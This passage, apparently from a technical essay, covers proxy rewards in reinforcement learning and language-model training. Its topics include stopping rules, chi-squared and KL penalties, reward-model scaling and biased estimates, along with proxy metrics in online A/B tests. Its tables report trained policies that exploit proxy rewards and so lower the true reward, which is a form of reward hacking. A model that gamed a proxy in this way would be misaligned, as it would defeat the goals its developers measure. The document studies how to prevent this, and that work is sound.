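To see how common the problem is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, trees and random decision problems with up to 512 situations. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and created ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often a proxy designed by people would fail.

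### Stopping early

If a developer can measure the true return after each round, the simplest remedy is to stop at its peak. With a threshold of 0.96, the peak comes after round 5, but the return is then only 0.5077, less than two rounds with the faithful label would give.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that does not require measuring the true reward during training. The developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once

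proxy gain per unit of distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction vector

The left-hand side shrinks as the path turns along more faces. Below this limit, at least one reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued. The rule therefore protects against the worst possible true reward, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising.

When they tested the rule on the same generated problems, it prevented every drop, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the problem. They acknowledge that the rule can leave the true reward lower than unrestricted training would. The rule suits cases where avoiding any decline matters more than the average result. If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as having no rule.

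### Limiting movement

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to the one that produced the original data. Each round of success conditioning automatically limits how far the policy moves, but only from where it was at the start of that round. Over many rounds, these small steps can take the policy arbitrarily far from the original, so preventing drift requires a limit on the total distance from the original policy.

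Laidlaw and colleagues turn their safety condition for correlated proxies into a training penalty of this kind. They maximise

average proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r its correlation with the true reward, both under the original policy, and χ² is the distance from that policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. The new policy scores higher on this formula than the original one only when it meets the safety condition.

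They prefer chi-squared to the more common KL divergence because it penalises rare actions more heavily, so a high proxy score is less likely to compensate for very unusual behaviour. They also measure distance by the situations the policy reaches, not only by its choices in each one. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the individual choices but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

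In the hundred-armed bandit, the condition allows a threshold of 0.84 for any number of rounds. For a threshold of 0.96, it guarantees that the return rises only in the first round, although the return rises for five. The condition is closely related to the stopping rule. When the behaviour policy pulls all the arms equally often, r is the cosine of the angle θ between the rewards, so √(1 − r²) equals sin θ.

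Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties. The usual one applies KL divergence to the policy's choices, and theirs applies chi-squared divergence to situations and choices together. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Original policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
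| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Their penalty turned a harmful proxy into a useful one in all five environments. In the traffic and glucose simulators, it achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator it achieved only about 11%, so limiting how far the policy moves can prevent harm without making the proxy a good substitute for the true reward. The two penalties gave similar results for the language model.

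These results also use each penalty's best strength. Finding that strength requires some measurements of the true reward or a good estimate of r. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than KL penalties, which makes it easier to choose a strength.

For a bandit, stopping after a few rounds of success conditioning can be equivalent to penalising movement away from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that maximise a reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales. If the reward is the logarithm of Q' and λ is 1/k, this multiplier is Q'^k, which is also the multiplier after k rounds of success conditioning, so each additional round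 has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

They also show that the true gain equals the covariance, under the original model, between the true reward and the rescaled multiplier. This is Russo's one-round result with a different multiplier. For k rounds in a bandit, it becomes

true gain = covariance of Q and Q'^k / average of Q'^k

with both the covariance and the average taken over the original policy. Someone who knew the arms' true and proxy values could therefore calculate the whole path in advance, including the turning point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues further prove that training on a proxy departs more from the ideal result when the reward errors are larger or the penalty is weaker. Averaging several reward models reduces the departure under mild assumptions, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

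### How far a reward model can take a policy

The right limit also depends on how much data went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied this for reward models trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. They start from a 2023 result by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then declines. Aouad and colleagues argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

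√(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Extra movement is useful only as long as the comparisons contain enough information to guide it, so K should grow with the logarithm of M. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their own exact formula disproves the square-root relation, but the two agree when the reward is normal. The best possible gain for a given KL divergence is then σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the reward's standard deviation.

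To test the predicted effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each new prompt they generated 8,192 answers, used the proxy to pick the best of N, and recorded the highest average true reward across values of N. With error-free comparisons, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies, far more than M or √M did.

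√log M did not always fit clearly better than log M. The two fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy comparisons. Whichever is right, more data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only 40%.

These results concern selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use comparisons made by people, and they leave both to future work. They also used the true reward to find each peak, so the experiment shows how the best limit should grow with the data but does not give a developer its value.

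### Switching to the faithful label

A developer could instead begin with the proxy, to benefit from its sharper discrimination, and later switch to the faithful label. In a bandit, j rounds with the proxy and m rounds with the faithful label give each arm a probability proportional to

π(a) × Q'(a)^j × Q(a)^m

The order of the rounds does not affect the final policy, but it does affect the returns of the intermediate policies and the resources needed, since using an easy-to-obtain proxy in early rounds can postpone the need for true returns.

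For the hundred-armed bandit, two rounds with a threshold of 0.84 followed by four with the faithful label bring the good arm's probability above one half. The faithful label alone takes eight rounds, and the threshold alone takes five. Switching is one round slower than using the threshold throughout, but the developer no longer has to trust that the arm that scores highest on the proxy is the best one.

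Switching to the faithful objective can also make up for a bad proxy, but only with considerable further training. Starting from the original policy takes eight faithful rounds. With a threshold of 0.96, the best point to switch is after five proxy rounds, which still leaves seven faithful rounds. After 30 proxy rounds, the developer would need 12.

In practice, switching by then may be too late, because no switch can bring back an action that has disappeared. After those 30 rounds, the policy pulls the good arm about once in 1,000 attempts, and roughly four in ten batches of 1,000 would contain no successful pull of it to copy. A developer who trained only on the successes in such a batch would lose the arm altogether. Some proxies eliminate a good action immediately, as the threshold of 0.84 did to the arm that always gave a reward of 0.6.

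Switching has less direct evidence behind it than the other two remedies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest refining the proxy during training whenever their rule shows that more information about the true reward is needed, but they mostly leave this to future work. The closest test is the schedule cited in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which switches from partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit helped there by giving the model some successes to learn from, not by separating actions more sharply.

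## Estimating the two quantities from data

The calculations so far have used the actions' exact values. A developer usually has only a log of each trial's action and return, and has to estimate from it whether a stricter success criterion would help.

The most obvious check, the average return of the selected trials, is misleading because it includes luck the new policy cannot repeat. In the hundred-armed bandit, raising the threshold from 0.84 to 0.99 increases the average return of the selected pulls from about 0.94 to more than 0.99, but it lowers the new policy's return from 0.512 to 0.501, below the original policy's return.

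### Scoring actions on separate trials

A better check is to estimate the new policy's expected return. For a bandit, this means multiplying each arm's share of the successes by its average return and adding up the results. If the same pulls are used for both numbers, the estimate still partly reflects luck.

Suppose the developer pulls each of the 100 arms ten times. Each successful pull then makes up a tenth of the average used to estimate its arm's true average. At a threshold of 0.84, successful pulls exceed their arms' true averages by about 0.43, so the estimate is about 0.043 too high, about five times the true gain of 0.008.

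The remedy is to select actions on one set of trials and score them on another. Here, the developer can score each successful pull by the average return of the other nine pulls of the same arm. The next table compares the two estimates. The standard error, calculated from the variances of the arms' returns and success labels, is the typical size of the random error in the estimate from separate pulls.

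| Success label | Pulls kept out of 1,000 | True gain | Average estimate, same pulls | Standard error, 1,000 pulls | Standard error, 10,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 504 | +0.003 | +0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Return above 0.84 | 271 | +0.008 | +0.05 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Return above 0.99 | 70 | −0.003 | +0.05 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

When scoring uses the same pulls, the harmful threshold looks about as good as the helpful one. Scoring on separate pulls removes almost all of this bias, but 1,000 pulls are too few to distinguish any of the three gains from zero. With 10,000 pulls, the threshold of 0.84 is clearly better than the faithful label, but the loss at 0.99 is still only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

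Stricter thresholds give noisier estimates because they keep fewer pulls. At a threshold of 0.99, only about 70 successes determine the new probabilities of 100 arms. In about six out of seven logs of 1,000 pulls, none of these successes would come from the good arm.

Estimates of alignment can be biased in the same way. If a developer calculates each arm's average return and success rate from the same ten pulls, a lucky pull raises both. At a threshold of 0.99, the correlation between the two would be about +0.3, although the true alignment is −0.18. Calculating the success rates and average returns from separate pulls removes the bias from the covariance, which determines the sign of alignment.

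Companies face this problem when they evaluate rules for choosing the winner of an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) call it the winner's curse, because the winning version's measured lead is usually partly luck. They divide each test's users into groups, pick the winner using all but one group, and measure its benefit on the group they left out. Enrolling more users in each test reduces the bias from reusing the same users, but collecting more tests doesn't remove it. Similarly, pulling each arm of the bandit more times would help, but adding arms would not.

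They applied this method to 123 past tests at Netflix. One of two new decision rules looked far better than the other when they reused the same users, but the two looked about equal when they used separate users. They estimated that their recommended rule would have produced 33% more total benefit than the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence for an improvement was suggestive but not strong.

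In longer tasks, a developer may never see the same situation twice, so there are no other pulls of the same arm to average. The developer can instead weight each trial's return by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the same actions. This works well only if the policies are similar. With a chi-squared distance of 0.52, as for the first proxy in the three-action example, 1,000 trials are about as informative as 1,000/1.52 = 660 trials of the new policy. This factor of 1.52 multiplies over successive choices, so after 20 independent choices with the same distance, even 10,000 trials are only about as informative as two. For text generation, sampling several continuations from the same point is usually more practical, since the developer can use some to select tokens and others to score them.

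### How far the policy moves

Russo proposes a diagnostic that needs no new trials or labels. After training the new policy, the developer takes successful trajectories that were not in the training data and calculates the chi-squared distance between the old and new action probabilities at each situation. The diagnostic is the sum of these distances along each trajectory, averaged over trajectories. By the chi-squared identity, it equals the relative improvement in the success rate, to first order.

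The calculation must include every available action, not just the one taken. Successful trajectories contain more of the actions that the new policy favours, so counting only the actions taken would overestimate the movement. In the hundred-armed bandit with a threshold of 0.84, this would make the estimate about two and a half times too large.

With a proxy, however, the diagnostic measures the proxy's action-influence, I', so a large movement is equally consistent with a large true gain and a large true loss. In a bandit, the relative gain can lie between −√(I × I') and +√(I × I'), depending on alignment, where I is the faithful label's action-influence. At a threshold of 0.99, I is 0.0062 and I' is 0.20, so the true return could rise or fall by up to 3.5%.

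The diagnostic is more useful if the developer also trains a policy on the faithful label. Comparing the two policies' movements gives the ratio of the discriminations, which determines how aligned the proxy must be to beat the faithful label. This break-even alignment is 0.33 for a threshold of 0.84 and 0.18 for a threshold of 0.99. The actual alignments are 0.86 and −0.18 respectively, but finding them requires true returns.

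Random errors also make the policy move. Suppose the developer again pulls each arm ten times and sets each arm's new probability to that arm's share of the successes. At a threshold of 0.84, the policy moves an average distance of about 0.3, compared with 0.06 for the exact policy. At 0.99, the average is about 1.5 instead of 0.20. Measuring the distance on separate trajectories doesn't fix this, because the errors are in the trained policy.

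A possible correction is to train two policies on separate halves of the data and multiply their relative changes in each action's probability, instead of squaring one policy's change. Random changes in the two policies then tend to cancel. Russo leaves open how well the diagnostic works in large-scale training.

### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Online companies have long weighed the sensitivity of short-term metrics against how well they agree with a slower goal, which the companies call the north star. The goal might be the number of people who still use a service six months later, but a typical A/B test lasts between a few days and three months. A proxy metric, such as clicks, responds to changes sooner or more clearly.

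Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, studied this trade-off in a large recommendation system. Their north star was the number of daily active users, averaged over the last seven days of a 30-day experiment. They compared 70 short-term metrics across more than 300 past experiments, using two measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric changed by a statistically significant amount.
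- Directionality is the correlation, across experiments, between the change in the metric and the long-term change in the north star.

Sensitivity corresponds to discrimination, directionality to alignment, and each experiment to an action. More sensitive metrics tended to be less correlated with the north star. The north star's own short-term value had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

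Zito and colleagues then searched for weighted averages of the metrics for which improving either measure would worsen the other. They chose one as their proxy and tested it on more than 500 related experiments from the following six months. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy also changed significantly 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star.

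In these later experiments, the proxy and the long-term north star never moved significantly in opposite directions. In other analyses, they did so in less than 1% of experiments. Testing on later experiments protects against choosing a proxy that fits only the original ones. But it compares the proxy with measured changes in the north star, and doesn't measure whether using the proxy led to better launch decisions.

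Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two considerations in one formula. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north star. This equals

√(reliability) × correlation between the true effects

where reliability is the share of the variance in the proxy's measured effects that comes from true effects and not from sampling error. If a company launches every change whose measured effect is positive, the formulas of Chou and colleagues imply that the average benefit is proportional to this quality. They assume that effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The benefit of deciding by the proxy, relative to deciding by the north star itself, is then

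√(proxy reliability / north star reliability) × correlation between the true effects

This has the same form as Russo's rule but defines sharpness differently. Russo's rule uses reliability, which approaches 1 for every metric as tests get larger, so a proxy can beat the north star only when measurements are noisy. Sharpness here is discrimination, which compares the spread of action values with their mean, so a proxy can beat the faithful label even with unlimited data. Success with proxy metrics therefore does not directly confirm Russo's rule.

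*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives an example from Netflix, where the north star is plays and the proxy is clicks. Across 15 tests with 50 treatment groups, the spread of measured effects was about 12 times the standard error for clicks and twice for plays. These ratios correspond to reliabilities of roughly 0.99 and 0.75, so under the simple launch rule, clicks would need a correlation above about 0.87 to beat plays. Requiring statistically significant effects, as Chou does, favours clicks further.

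He estimates that clicks alone would do better than plays alone at every test size in the data, and that a weighted average would do better than either. The best weight on clicks is 52% with 5 million users per group but only about 10% with 25 million. His simulations also show that when tests rely only on an imperfect proxy, larger tests are more likely to detect effects on the proxy that don't benefit the north star, so the share of useless changes that pass increases.

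Using the same users to measure the proxy and the north star can distort the comparison, as using the same pulls did in the bandit. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examined 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. When the study used the same customers to make each decision and to measure its benefit, the standard method of choosing a proxy appeared to earn a reward of 0.562. With separate customers, the reward was 0.249.

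Subtracting the shared error from the correlations often made the ranking of proxies worse. Metrics with more shared error also tended to agree better with the north star on separate customers, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Provenzano gives an example of two proxies whose true covariances with the north star are 1.0 and 0.8, and whose shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4. Subtracting the errors shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2 but barely changes the random noise from having few experiments, so ranking them as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments.

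This advantage of leaving the error in depends on the data. In the hundred-armed bandit, the shared luck adds slightly more to the estimate for the harmful threshold of 0.99 than to the estimate for 0.84. The delayed-feedback study avoided much of the problem by averaging over many users per message.

Measurements can also end too soon to capture long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Participants mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the same decisions as the long-term result. They agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign, and that the short-term version of the north star is often hard to beat as a proxy. Zito and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the short-term north star never indicated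 the wrong direction in their later experiments but was often inconclusive.

The exceptions include changes to content quality. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality criteria from its ranking system for a random group of users. The largest effects came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages built mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.
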